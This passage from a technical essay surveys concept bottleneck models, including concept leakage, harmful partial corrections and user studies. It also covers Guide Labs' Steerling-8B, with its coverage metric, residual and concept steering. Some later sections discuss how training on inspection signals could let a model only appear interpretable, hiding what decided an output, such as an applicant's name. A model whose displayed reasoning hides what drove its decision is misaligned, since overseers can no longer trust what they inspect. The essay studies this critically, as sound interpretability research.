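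Concept AUC covers only the 22 named units. If the free units relied on compression traces, like those that misled Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks, the AUC could still be 93.65%.

The overlap in weights is more informative, because it shows that the hybrid's head ranks the named concepts much as the independent one does. But many small weights can together contribute more to the score than a few large ones. Suppose that five named concepts have weights of 1, the 500 free units have weights of 0.1, and every unit has the value 1. The five largest weights all belong to named concepts, yet those concepts contribute 5 to the score and the free units contribute 50. The size of a free unit's weight is also somewhat arbitrary. If we multiplied a free unit's values by 100 and divided its weights by 100, every prediction would stay the same, but the unit would probably drop out of the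 top five.

A better test would add up the contributions, as Madsen and colleagues' coverage measure does. The residual in Steerling-8B needs to be measured the same way. But coverage would still show only how much of the score came from free units, not what those units had detected.

Espinosa Zarlenga uses these measures because earlier work relied on them, and acknowledges that they may not detect whether a head reasons about concepts as an expert would. The results therefore counter the claim that leakage must worsen the standard measures, but they do not address concerns about problems that those measures cannot detect.

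These critics could meet the demand for a falsifiable claim by planting a hidden reason for the network's predictions. For example, they could compress the training photographs of half the species, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, and check which measures changed. The hybrid would be especially vulnerable, since its free units could pass the compression trace directly to the head. A strict bottleneck with rounded values could also be affected, because its encoder could use the trace to help identify the species and then output that species' usual attributes.

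## What happens when a person corrects the concepts

Designers of hybrid networks usually present the ability to correct concepts as the main practical benefit. If correcting a wrong concept value reliably improves the answer, users gain some control over the network without understanding the encoder, so the encoder's opacity matters less.

### Corrections from a perfect source

The claim began with experiments in which Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the values in the dataset's annotations, to simulate an expert who never makes mistakes. Nobody corrected the concepts by hand.

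Koh and colleagues' x-ray model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Before any corrections, its root-mean-square error was 0.418 with sequential or joint training and 0.435 with independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts, in an order that Koh and colleagues had worked out on separate x-rays, reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, probably because its head, which predicts the grade from the concepts, had trained on true concept values.

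Before any corrections, the bird classifiers had error rates of 24.0% (independent), 24.3% (sequential) and 19.9% (joint), compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Accuracy improved substantially only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. The researchers chose the groups at random, so many corrections probably had little to do with the bird in question.

These results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge for the birds. The researchers set the "true" bird attributes by majority vote within each species, so supplying a crow's "true" wing colour requires knowing that the bird is a crow. Each correction therefore gave the model a hint about the species. The x-rays have a milder version of this problem. For eight of the ten concepts, radiologists assessed only patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers set the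 values for everyone else to zero.

Corrections did not always help. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels very little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted x-ray concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less with a linear head than with a three-layer one, even though the models were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

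### When the right value makes the prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, give a name to this failure. Let S be the set of concepts that someone corrects, and let R(S) be the model's average loss after those corrections, while any unlabelled values z stay as they were. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

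where R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. A positive η(S) means that true information has made the model worse. The harm is full if S contains every named concept and partial if it contains only some of them. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few people will check 112 attributes of a bird.

Verghese and colleagues prove that benign leakage does not rule out such harm. A correction can raise the average squared error by any chosen amount while localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as anyone likes. Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed the idea of benign leakage, is a coauthor of the paper.

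Their proof constructs a small model, which a cancer example can illustrate. Suppose a patient's risk score is c + 10u, where c is 1 if the tumour is high-grade and u is 1 if the cancer has spread. Each condition holds for half the patients, independently of the other. The model has a named unit for the grade, ĉ, which is wrong for 1% of patients. It also has one free unit, z.

The free unit does not store u directly. It stores z = ĉ XOR u, which is 1 when the predicted grade and the spread differ. The head can recover u by computing ĉ XOR z, so it outputs

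ĉ + 10(ĉ XOR z)

Now take a patient with a low-grade tumour that has not spread, whose true score is 0. The encoder wrongly reports a high grade, and a doctor corrects it:

| | Grade, ĉ | Free unit, z | Spread, as the head decodes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The doctor's correction removes an error of 1 but creates an error of 10. The free unit still has the value that the encoder computed from the wrong grade, so the head now decodes the spread incorrectly. Across all patients, the average squared error rises from 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to 0.01 × 10² = 1. In general, if the encoder is wrong with probability p and the spread has weight b, this average changes from p to b²p.

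This model comes close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage. Given the free unit, the named unit adds 1 bit of information about the score, as much as the true grade provides. The free unit should contain the 1 bit about spread that the grade leaves out, but it contains only 0.92 bits. This shortfall shrinks towards zero as the encoder makes fewer mistakes.

The error can rise by "any chosen amount" because a larger b also stretches the scale of the scores. If we rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the correction would raise the average squared error by only about 0.008. In this construction the rise could never exceed p, since the prediction changes only for patients whose grade was wrong. But the hundredfold increase would remain, and every correction of a wrong grade would still make the prediction worse. The theorem shows only that the two conditions allow such codes, not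 that trained networks learn them.

### Training a network to accept corrections

Verghese and colleagues tested two additions to the training loss. The first, which Espinosa Zarlenga used to encourage benign leakage, rewards good predictions after all the concepts have been corrected, but not when only some have been.

The second addition covers those steps. During training, the method corrects a random set of concepts S, then one more concept i, and penalises any increase in the loss:

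max(0, L(S and i corrected) − L(S corrected))

This penalty can change the head and the free units but not the concept predictions, because the network might otherwise reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

The first test used artificial data with five named concepts and two to fifteen hidden ones. Without either addition, 84% of the possible orders of correction were harmful. Harm tended to be greater when the answer depended more on the hidden concepts.

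The bird experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts drawn from the 312 original attributes. Three hybrid networks were trained on each set, and the concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. Without the additions, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With the first addition, a full correction reduced it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders included a point at which the model was worse than with no corrections. The penalty on individual steps lowered that share to 51.4% and reduced the average largest increase in loss during correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004. All three kinds of network were about 78% accurate before corrections.

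These harms are small. If the loss is the usual log loss, an increase of 0.0198 means that the probability of the right species typically fell by about 2% of its value. Perhaps more surprisingly, a full correction with 50 true values barely reduced the loss even with the first addition, possibly because the head relied mostly on the free units. The figures are averages over photographs, so an order of correction that looks safe could still make some predictions worse.

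Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections cause harm by creating unfamiliar combinations. If someone corrects a bird's wing colour but leaves a wrong tail colour, the head may receive a pair of values that never occurred together in training. This could happen even with a complete list of concepts and no side channel.

### Corrections on noisy images

Corrections should be most useful when the encoder performs poorly on an image that a person can still read, such as a noisy x-ray. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding specks of noise to photographs and then correcting the concepts in random order.

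In an ordinary concept bottleneck, accuracy on noisy images rose to match accuracy on clean ones by the time a person had corrected every concept. A correction sets a concept to the same value regardless of the photograph, so after a full correction nothing from the noisy image reaches the head.

Concept embedding models did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones, even after every concept was corrected. The models' concept vectors carry extra information about the image, and corrections don't remove it. When noise distorts this information, the head can make wrong predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and found the same weakness in side channels.

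Leaving out the extra information that causes trouble on noisy images lowers accuracy on familiar ones. On clean bird photographs, with only a quarter of the concepts available, the ordinary bottleneck was 56.5% accurate and the concept embedding model was 74.4% accurate.

Their proposed remedy, MixCEM, tries to use the extra information only when it is safe. It gives each concept a vector with a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

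vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂)) × image-dependent part

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept, and H is its entropy in bits, which is highest when the model is least certain. At p̂ = 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The method relies on the paper's observation that concept predictions tend to become less certain on noisy images.

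MixCEM matched the concept embedding model on the clean bird photographs, with 74.5% accuracy. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts available, it was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model after corrections. But without corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy on the birds to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model.

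Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that MixCEM may fail when noise makes a concept unreadable to the expert as well. An encoder can also be confident and wrong. If it had learned a shortcut like the compression traces that misled Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks, it might show no uncertainty, and the misleading information would still reach the head.

### Corrections by people

All these experiments took their corrections from a dataset. People may overlook wrong values, change right ones or decide not to bother.

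*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with real users. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck that was right on 70% of them. Seven clinicians made a total of 93 changes to concept values, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who made changes were 78.6% accurate and those who made none were 78.0% accurate, a difference well within chance for such a small group.

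In the second study, 104 people, none of them professional players, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some groups had a 99% accurate model and others had an 81% accurate one. When players changed concept values, they agreed with the model more often (86.7% against 77.1%), but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust in this. They also found that people's changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers, except with the weaker Blackjack model.

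Corrections worked better in a document recommendation system cited by Furby and colleagues, where users' edits to concepts improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. But those users were presumably describing what they wanted to read, which they know better than any model does, while a clinician correcting the concepts for a skin image has no such advantage.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran much larger studies, analysing data from 363 people who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 who classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

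They assigned each participant to one of four levels of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw concepts did better than those with no support, but the three groups with support did not differ significantly from one another on either task. Copying the model's answer every time would have scored 80%, so even the best groups were only slightly more accurate than the model alone.

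The results for reliance are more encouraging. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts but could not change them. Seeing the concepts seems to have helped some people notice the error. There was no significant benefit of this kind in the sparrow task.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The others mostly changed the values they should have, but their corrections were far from perfect. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. For sparrows, where the concepts were easier to see, they changed 33% and 5%. At these rates, people would correct more values than they spoiled only if at least 29% of the model's values were wrong to begin with for emails, or about 13% for sparrows. This may be one reason why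 changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy on sparrows (88% against 79%) but not on emails (82% against 83%).

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, the rest were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. This comparison is weaker than the original, because people who use an optional tool may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. That supports their case but does not prove it, since carefulness may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

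Interaction did not increase trust. In both studies, people who changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This may have been a sensible adjustment, because the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

The sparrow study also had favourable conditions. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs in which all six features were visible, and checked the annotations by hand. They also excluded 38% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Those excluded came disproportionately from the group with no support, so the comparison with unaided people is less reliable than one would expect from the sample size. Even so, these results are better evidence of the practical benefit than Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections, and they suggest that the benefit is modest and depends on the task.

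### What a successful correction reveals

Espinosa Zarlenga describes a model's response to corrections as a practical test of whether it uses its concepts properly. This is fair as far as the head is concerned. If correcting "yellow belly" lowers the score for a crow, the head uses that concept as a birdwatcher would expect. But the correction shows very little about how the encoder computed the original value.

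In a strict bottleneck, the output after a full correction is f(c), which depends on neither the photograph x nor the encoder g. The results would be the same whether the encoder relied on the wings, relied on the scenery, or produced random numbers. The worse the encoder, the more a full correction will improve the model's accuracy, so a large gain is not evidence of a good encoder. After a partial correction, the encoder still supplies the remaining values, but a better answer shows only that the head responded well to the corrected ones.

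Failed corrections can reveal more about what the head uses. If noise in the image still affects accuracy after someone has corrected every concept, other information must be reaching the head. If replacing predicted concept values with true ones makes a strict bottleneck less accurate, the head has probably learned to use values that don't match their labels. Neither result identifies the hidden information, but both show that the concept labels describe the head's input incompletely or misleadingly. The same limits apply to steering a language model such as Steerling-8B through its concepts.

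Corrections also depend on someone noticing the mistake. An encoder that infers tail colour from the rest of the bird will usually produce a plausible value, and people left most of the wrong values unchanged even when the features were clearly visible. Someone who carefully checked every concept would catch these errors, but would be doing the encoder's work by hand.

Changing the image is a more direct way to learn about the encoder. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images with each species pasted onto its own type of background, such as a forest path for one species of cuckoo, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the concept bottlenecks misidentified 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds and is less correlated with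 any one of them.

The bottlenecks' encoders were still affected by the scenery. They got about 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. The 7% error rate is worse than it sounds, because a typical bird has only about one attribute in ten, so an encoder that always predicted "absent" would be wrong about 10% of the time.

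## A language model with a concept layer

A concept layer in an image classifier only has to cover what matters for one task, such as identifying birds. In a language model, it has to cover almost any topic, and the model's head has to choose among about 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, to show that a concept layer can work at this scale. The model has 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier networks with concept layers as much smaller, with far fewer concepts.

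Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and can fill them in any order, so like DiffusionGemma it does not have to write from left to right. For each blank, a transformer with 32 layers computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to the head, which multiplies it by a list of weights W_y to get a score, or logit, for each token y. Steerling-8B splits h into parts after the transformer has finished and before the head, so the transformer corresponds to the bird classifier's encoder.

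### Three parts that always add up

Two small networks read the hidden state. One gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of 33,732 known concepts, which have labels in the training data. The other does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. Each concept also has a vector of 4,096 numbers that it learns in training. The model multiplies each vector by the concept's value and adds up the results:

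- known part: k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …
- unknown part: û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …
- residual: ε = h − k̂ − û

The head receives h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, so the score for token y is

ℓ(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Madsen and colleagues correctly stress that this involves no approximation, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. This means h̄ would equal h even if the concepts meant nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "goal" gets a score of 6 in a sentence about football, with 4 from known concepts, 1 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. If someone replaced every concept vector with random numbers, the known concepts might contribute 0.3 and the unknown ones −0.5. The residual would then contribute 6.2, and the total would still be 6.

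It also follows that someone could delete the concept module from the finished model without changing its output. Deleting the bird classifier's concept layer would break it, because its head receives only the 112 attributes. In Steerling-8B, changing a concept's value in this formula affects the output only if the residual keeps its old value. If the model recalculated the residual, the two changes would cancel out.

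Training gives the concepts a larger role than this suggests. Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to the residual, randomly setting 10% of its values to zero in the main run and 30% later. For part of the training, they also replace k̂ with a version computed from the true labels. The head therefore doesn't always receive h intact, which creates some pressure for it to learn to use the concept vectors. How much it relies on them has to be measured.

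### What the labels describe

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one, called Atlas. They had a language model tag 44 million passages, each roughly a paragraph long. They sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. A language model scored a sample of these labels at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

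In a human check of the Atlas, nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names, and judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses. In a second round, annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but different concepts. These ratings are decent evidence that the names fit the words, but they don't test whether the matching units in Steerling-8B follow those concepts.

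Nearly all the concepts, about 33,600, describe the topic of a passage. Another 80 describe its tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and 8 cover categories relevant to AI alignment. This limits what even a perfect reading of the concepts could explain. If the model completes "27 + 15 =", a high value for "arithmetic" would help explain why it writes a number, but not why it writes 42.

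The unknown concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) multiplies each concept's vector by the head's weights to see which tokens score highest. The concepts identified this way include one for British spellings and another for "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's vectors, unknown concepts mostly fall between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45, but a language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

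Names found this way describe which words a concept promotes, not what in the text activates it. Madsen and colleagues' main check on the known concepts has the same limit. A language model rates how well each concept's name matches its highest-scoring tokens, and the average rating is 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many of the tokens are off topic and 4 means a few are.

Guide Labs argues that methods applied after training can't find a unique set of concepts, because many ways of dividing up a hidden state fit equally well. The same objection seems to apply to Steerling-8B's unknown concepts, which, like the units of a disentangled autoencoder, have no labels to define them.

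### Training the split

A label applies to a whole passage, so it doesn't identify which words express the concept. If k_t is a concept's value at token t, the model's probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Three tokens with values of 0.5 give 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. (In training, the product covers only the blanks that the model has to fill.) Training then minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

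- The word loss is the equivalent of the bird classifier's task loss, with tokens in place of species.
- The concept loss compares P with the label, using the same formula as the bird classifier.
- The reconstruction loss is ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels. It trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out.
- The independence loss grows with the covariance between k̂ and û, to discourage the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already contain.

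The concept loss ended at 0.002, but a model could get close to that without using the text. In a sample that Madsen and colleagues used to test their labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage.

*Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Even that score allows many errors. If it holds within a single passage, a concept that is present would rank below nearly 1,300 absent ones on average, although a few present concepts ranked very low could account for much of that average. The finished model uses only the 32 highest-ranked known concepts for each token.

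One of the small trials before the main run shows more clearly how loosely the concepts' names match the words they promote. Madsen and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters. In one, the head received concepts computed from the true labels at least half the time. In the other, they phased this out, and the head came to depend on the model's own concept predictions. The match between names and promoted words rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first model and stalled near 2.6 in the second, although both models predicted text equally well.

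So the word loss did not train the model to keep its concepts in line with their names. Madsen and colleagues see a risk of leakage when the head relies on predicted concepts. They therefore kept supplying the label-based concepts throughout the main run and withdrew them only in the next stage, mid-training. The score did not fall when they did this, which is encouraging, but it was not a direct test for leakage.

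### What coverage measures

Since the parts always add up, the more informative figure is coverage. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues calculate it as

coverage = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over many predictions. After mid-training it was 0.876.

The formula uses absolute values, so large contributions that cancel out can raise coverage. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. Coverage is (10 + 9)/(10 + 9 + 1) = 0.95, but the token's total score is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, and the residual supplies half of it.

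Another difficulty is that a token's probability depends on how its score compares with the scores of other tokens. Suppose that known concepts add 10 to both "goal" and "match", unknown concepts add nothing, and the residual adds 1 to "goal" and subtracts 1 from "match". Coverage is then 10/11, or 0.91, for each word. The scores are 11 and 9, which makes "goal" more than seven times as likely as "match". The known concepts explain why both football words score highly, but the whole difference between them comes from the residual.

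These cases are invented, and real contributions may cancel much less. But cancellation is more likely when the known and unknown parts overlap, and Madsen and colleagues had trouble keeping them separate. The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of pretraining, then rose to a peak of about 2.7. They attribute the rise to blanking out more of the text and, at the same time, giving the model fewer label-based concepts.

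| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between names and words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In mid-training, they blanked out less text and added a second independence term, which covers the residual. The independence loss fell by 19%, then nearly doubled when they trained the model to follow instructions, ending higher than at any earlier stage. They hypothesize that concepts in a conversation behave differently from those in ordinary documents. Coverage rose in the same period, but this is hard to interpret as an improvement if the two parts were also becoming more entangled. The independence loss also rises when the vectors get longer, so it isn't a pure measure of overlap.

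Coverage also combines the known and unknown concepts, although only the known ones had meanings before training. A model could score 0.876 with most of that coming from the unknown concepts. If the known concepts contributed nothing, the reconstruction loss would train the unknown part to copy h, and a good copy would produce high coverage.

In one of the small trials, Madsen and colleagues compressed the unknown concepts' vectors to save memory. Coverage fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the match between the known concepts' names and words stayed the same. This suggests that the unknown concepts accounted for a sizeable share of coverage, at least in a small model. Shuffling the concept labels between passages and retraining a small model, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* did with images, would test this more directly. If coverage stayed near 0.88, it would depend little on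 what the known concepts mean.

### Two ways to remove the residual

The residual is a side channel. To test how much the model needs it, Guide Labs removed it from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Guide Labs takes this to mean that the model mostly relies on its concepts, "both supervised or discovered". The result is evidence against the idea that the model's performance comes entirely from the residual. But the remaining concepts include the 101,196 unknown ones, and multiple-choice benchmarks may miss damage that would be obvious in longer text.

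Madsen and colleagues also tried training a small model without a residual from the start. Coverage was then necessarily 1.0, because nothing else reached the head. But this model was worse at predicting text from the beginning and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with the residual. Guessing would give 25%, so the model without the residual lost nearly half of the improvement over chance. They kept the residual because they didn't know how much the gap might grow in a larger model.

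The two results can both be right. Dropout had prepared the finished model to work with a damaged residual. The residual may also matter more for learning than for generating text. Without it, the word loss can adjust the transformer only through the concept networks, and Madsen and colleagues block the training signal that would pass through the unknown one. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the transformer learned much through a route that bypasses the concepts, even if the finished model can work without that route.

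The design Guide Labs described earlier had no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) gave the head's input as k̂ + û and wrote that "every prediction must go through concepts". The released model has a weaker guarantee. Ismail et al. also reported that models learned almost equally well with and without a concept module, which is hard to reconcile with the later trial.

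### The price in capability

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all well behind today's best, average between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues point out that the six used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B, and conclude that a model can be interpretable and still competitive. That seems fair, but the models also differed in training data and design, so the comparison can't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance.

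Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison in smaller experiments, training the same kinds of transformer with and without the module. They describe the module's harm to performance as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. Loss fell slightly faster with computing power in the models with concepts, roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.070, compared with −0.060 for ordinary left-to-right models. They attribute the steeper slope to the smallest models, where the huge list of concepts is a burden.

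The forecasts for larger models are much less certain. Each slope is based on four levels of computing power, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the highest level. One curve predicted its loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. However, the same curve's estimate of the lowest loss this type of model could reach was 1.94, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 2.47.

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale, and all four of their measures move in the right direction. For the independence loss, a curve based on computing power alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and one based on model size and amount of training text predicted 0.62. The actual figure after mid-training was 1.55, better than the first forecast but worse than the second. Coverage was also between its two forecasts, 0.915 and 0.844.

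The module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows. It is 89% when the transformer has about 10 million parameters, about 12% at 1.5 billion and 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues project less than 1% for the largest models. The share falls because the number of concepts stays fixed. Doubling the length of the hidden state doubles the size of the concept vectors but roughly quadruples the number of weights in each transformer layer.

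Madsen and colleagues rightly present this as good news about overhead, but it also supports the critics' premise that most of the computation happens before the readable layer. On this measure, the unread share rises from 11% in the smallest model to 96% in Steerling-8B and over 99% in the projection. The module comes after all 32 layers, so, as in the bird classifier, counting it as readable barely reduces the opaque serial depth of each prediction.

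### Steering

Steering is the language-model version of correcting a concept. Someone chooses a concept, such as "wide-angle photography", to make the model write more or less about it. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable steering has to be designed into the model, because an ordinary model may not have controllable concepts.

Steerling-8B's method adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at every blank position, starting at a chosen transformer layer and repeating at each later one, rather than simply raising the concept's value at the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

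| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the pretrained model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the model's writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never been trained with an added concept vector and had no way to respond to one.

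They fixed this by training the model to respond to added concept vectors. In four short phases of mid-training, they rewarded it for activating the matching concept and for giving more probability to words typical of that concept. Steering improved, with no clear loss of ability on other tasks, but the combined score was still slightly below what the pretrained model had achieved with a plain description in the prompt.

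This training makes the model more useful but makes steering weaker evidence of why it produces a given output. If a model has learned to write about photography whenever it receives the photography vector, its doing so shows that the training worked, but the same vector may not explain why the model mentioned a camera when nobody was steering it.

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues push the hidden state in the direction opposite to the concept and lower the scores of the words that the concept promotes. They had to limit the second step to those words, because subtracting the whole concept promoted unrelated ones. For example, subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" made the model favour "problem" and "breakpoints". Lowering the scores works much like a penalty on a list of words, and could succeed whether or not the concept had influenced the original answer.

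Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives the most practical case for control. Before any training to refuse harmful requests, Steerling-8B gave harmful answers to 80% of a set of harmful prompts. Suppressing concepts and copying in the concept values of the sentence "I cannot help with that" reduced this to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this worked better than training another 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 corrected examples.

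That is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining. But someone has to know which prompts are harmful before replacing their concept values with a refusal, and the 29% doesn't measure how many harmless requests would also be refused. Guide Labs acknowledges it has only begun testing the method's reliability.

### Reasons or topics

Guide Labs argues more broadly that training should create the explanation, so that people don't have to search for one afterwards. Madsen and colleagues note that two ordinary models can perform equally well but work quite differently inside, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. If models are trained with a fixed list of concepts and a fixed way of adding them up, people can examine them all in the same way. A user can also rank the concepts behind an output, change one and see the effect at once.

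*Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the model may only appear interpretable. It calls the method "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals people use to inspect it. The worry is that training on concept labels could teach the model to display sensible concepts that do not affect its decisions.

The objection is too strong if taken literally, because changing one concept's value while holding the others fixed does change the scores. It has more force if "decision" means what the transformer did before the split. Suppose a bank asks the model whether to approve a loan, and the applicant's name pushes the transformer towards "decline". By the last layer, the hidden state may contain little more than the decision and some vocabulary about lending. The concept module would then list "credit risk", even though the applicant's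 name influenced the decision.

The concept loss could even encourage this. Its labels describe the passage that the model is writing, not the one that influenced it. A refusal that never mentions ethnicity would have no demographic label, so training would push the demographic concepts towards zero for that passage, even if the applicant's name had decided the outcome. Nobody has observed this in Steerling-8B, but the hypothetical case shows that the model could pass every check on its concepts, including correct labels and high coverage, and still omit the factor that decided the outcome.

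Guide Labs provides another way to look behind the concept layer. Ismail and colleagues calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to a concept or an output token. They start with the model's representation of a blank, move in small steps towards the real word, and add up how strongly the output responds at each step. In the loan example, this might reveal that the applicant's name had a large influence. That would be valuable, but it would come from this method and the model's training with blanks, not from the named concepts.

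Madsen and colleagues argue that the method suits Steerling-8B because the model's training included blanks, so the starting point is meaningful. They add that the model has trained on every state along the path. This second claim seems doubtful, since the intermediate steps are blends of a blank and a word, and the model normally receives one or the other.

All the measurements of Steerling-8B discussed here come from Guide Labs. The company has released the weights, so outside researchers can run their own tests, including some version of the loan example. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that no shared benchmark yet compares ways of building concepts into language models. Shani also warns that making concepts explicit doesn't settle whether a model represents them or has only learned something correlated with them. One suggestion is to retrain models from different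 random starting points and check whether the same representations appear each time.

### Other readable language models

Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottleneck language models that are closer to the bird classifier. For each task, such as sorting news articles or judging the sentiment of reviews, they had ChatGPT propose a short list of relevant concepts. A person can check a short list much more easily than Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts, but Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for training a general model.

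Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give each word several vectors. These aren't named concepts, but they tend to capture different senses or uses of the word. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the vectors for the words so far. The vectors stay the same in every sentence, so people can study them once and edit them. A transformer still computes the weights, and how it does so is unconstrained. People might be able to read the senses of "bank" from its vectors, but the reason the model weighted the river sense above the money sense would remain inside the transformer.

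PRISM, which Ley and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces concepts with learned prototypes, much as ProtoPNet does to classify birds. It builds each prediction from a small number of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A reader can look up those examples instead of relying on a name that someone gave to a vector. However, the explanation still depends on how the network measures similarity, which was ProtoPNet's weak point.

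## Opaque encoders in scientific models

Guide Labs had to create its own list of concepts for Steerling-8B. Scientists often already have one, in gene databases or physical laws, and can build it into a network by restricting which units connect or what the layers can compute. These networks are a harder test of the opacity argument than bird classifiers, because people can sometimes interpret more than one layer and, in a few cases, replace the opaque layers with a formula.

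### Decoders wired to gene sets

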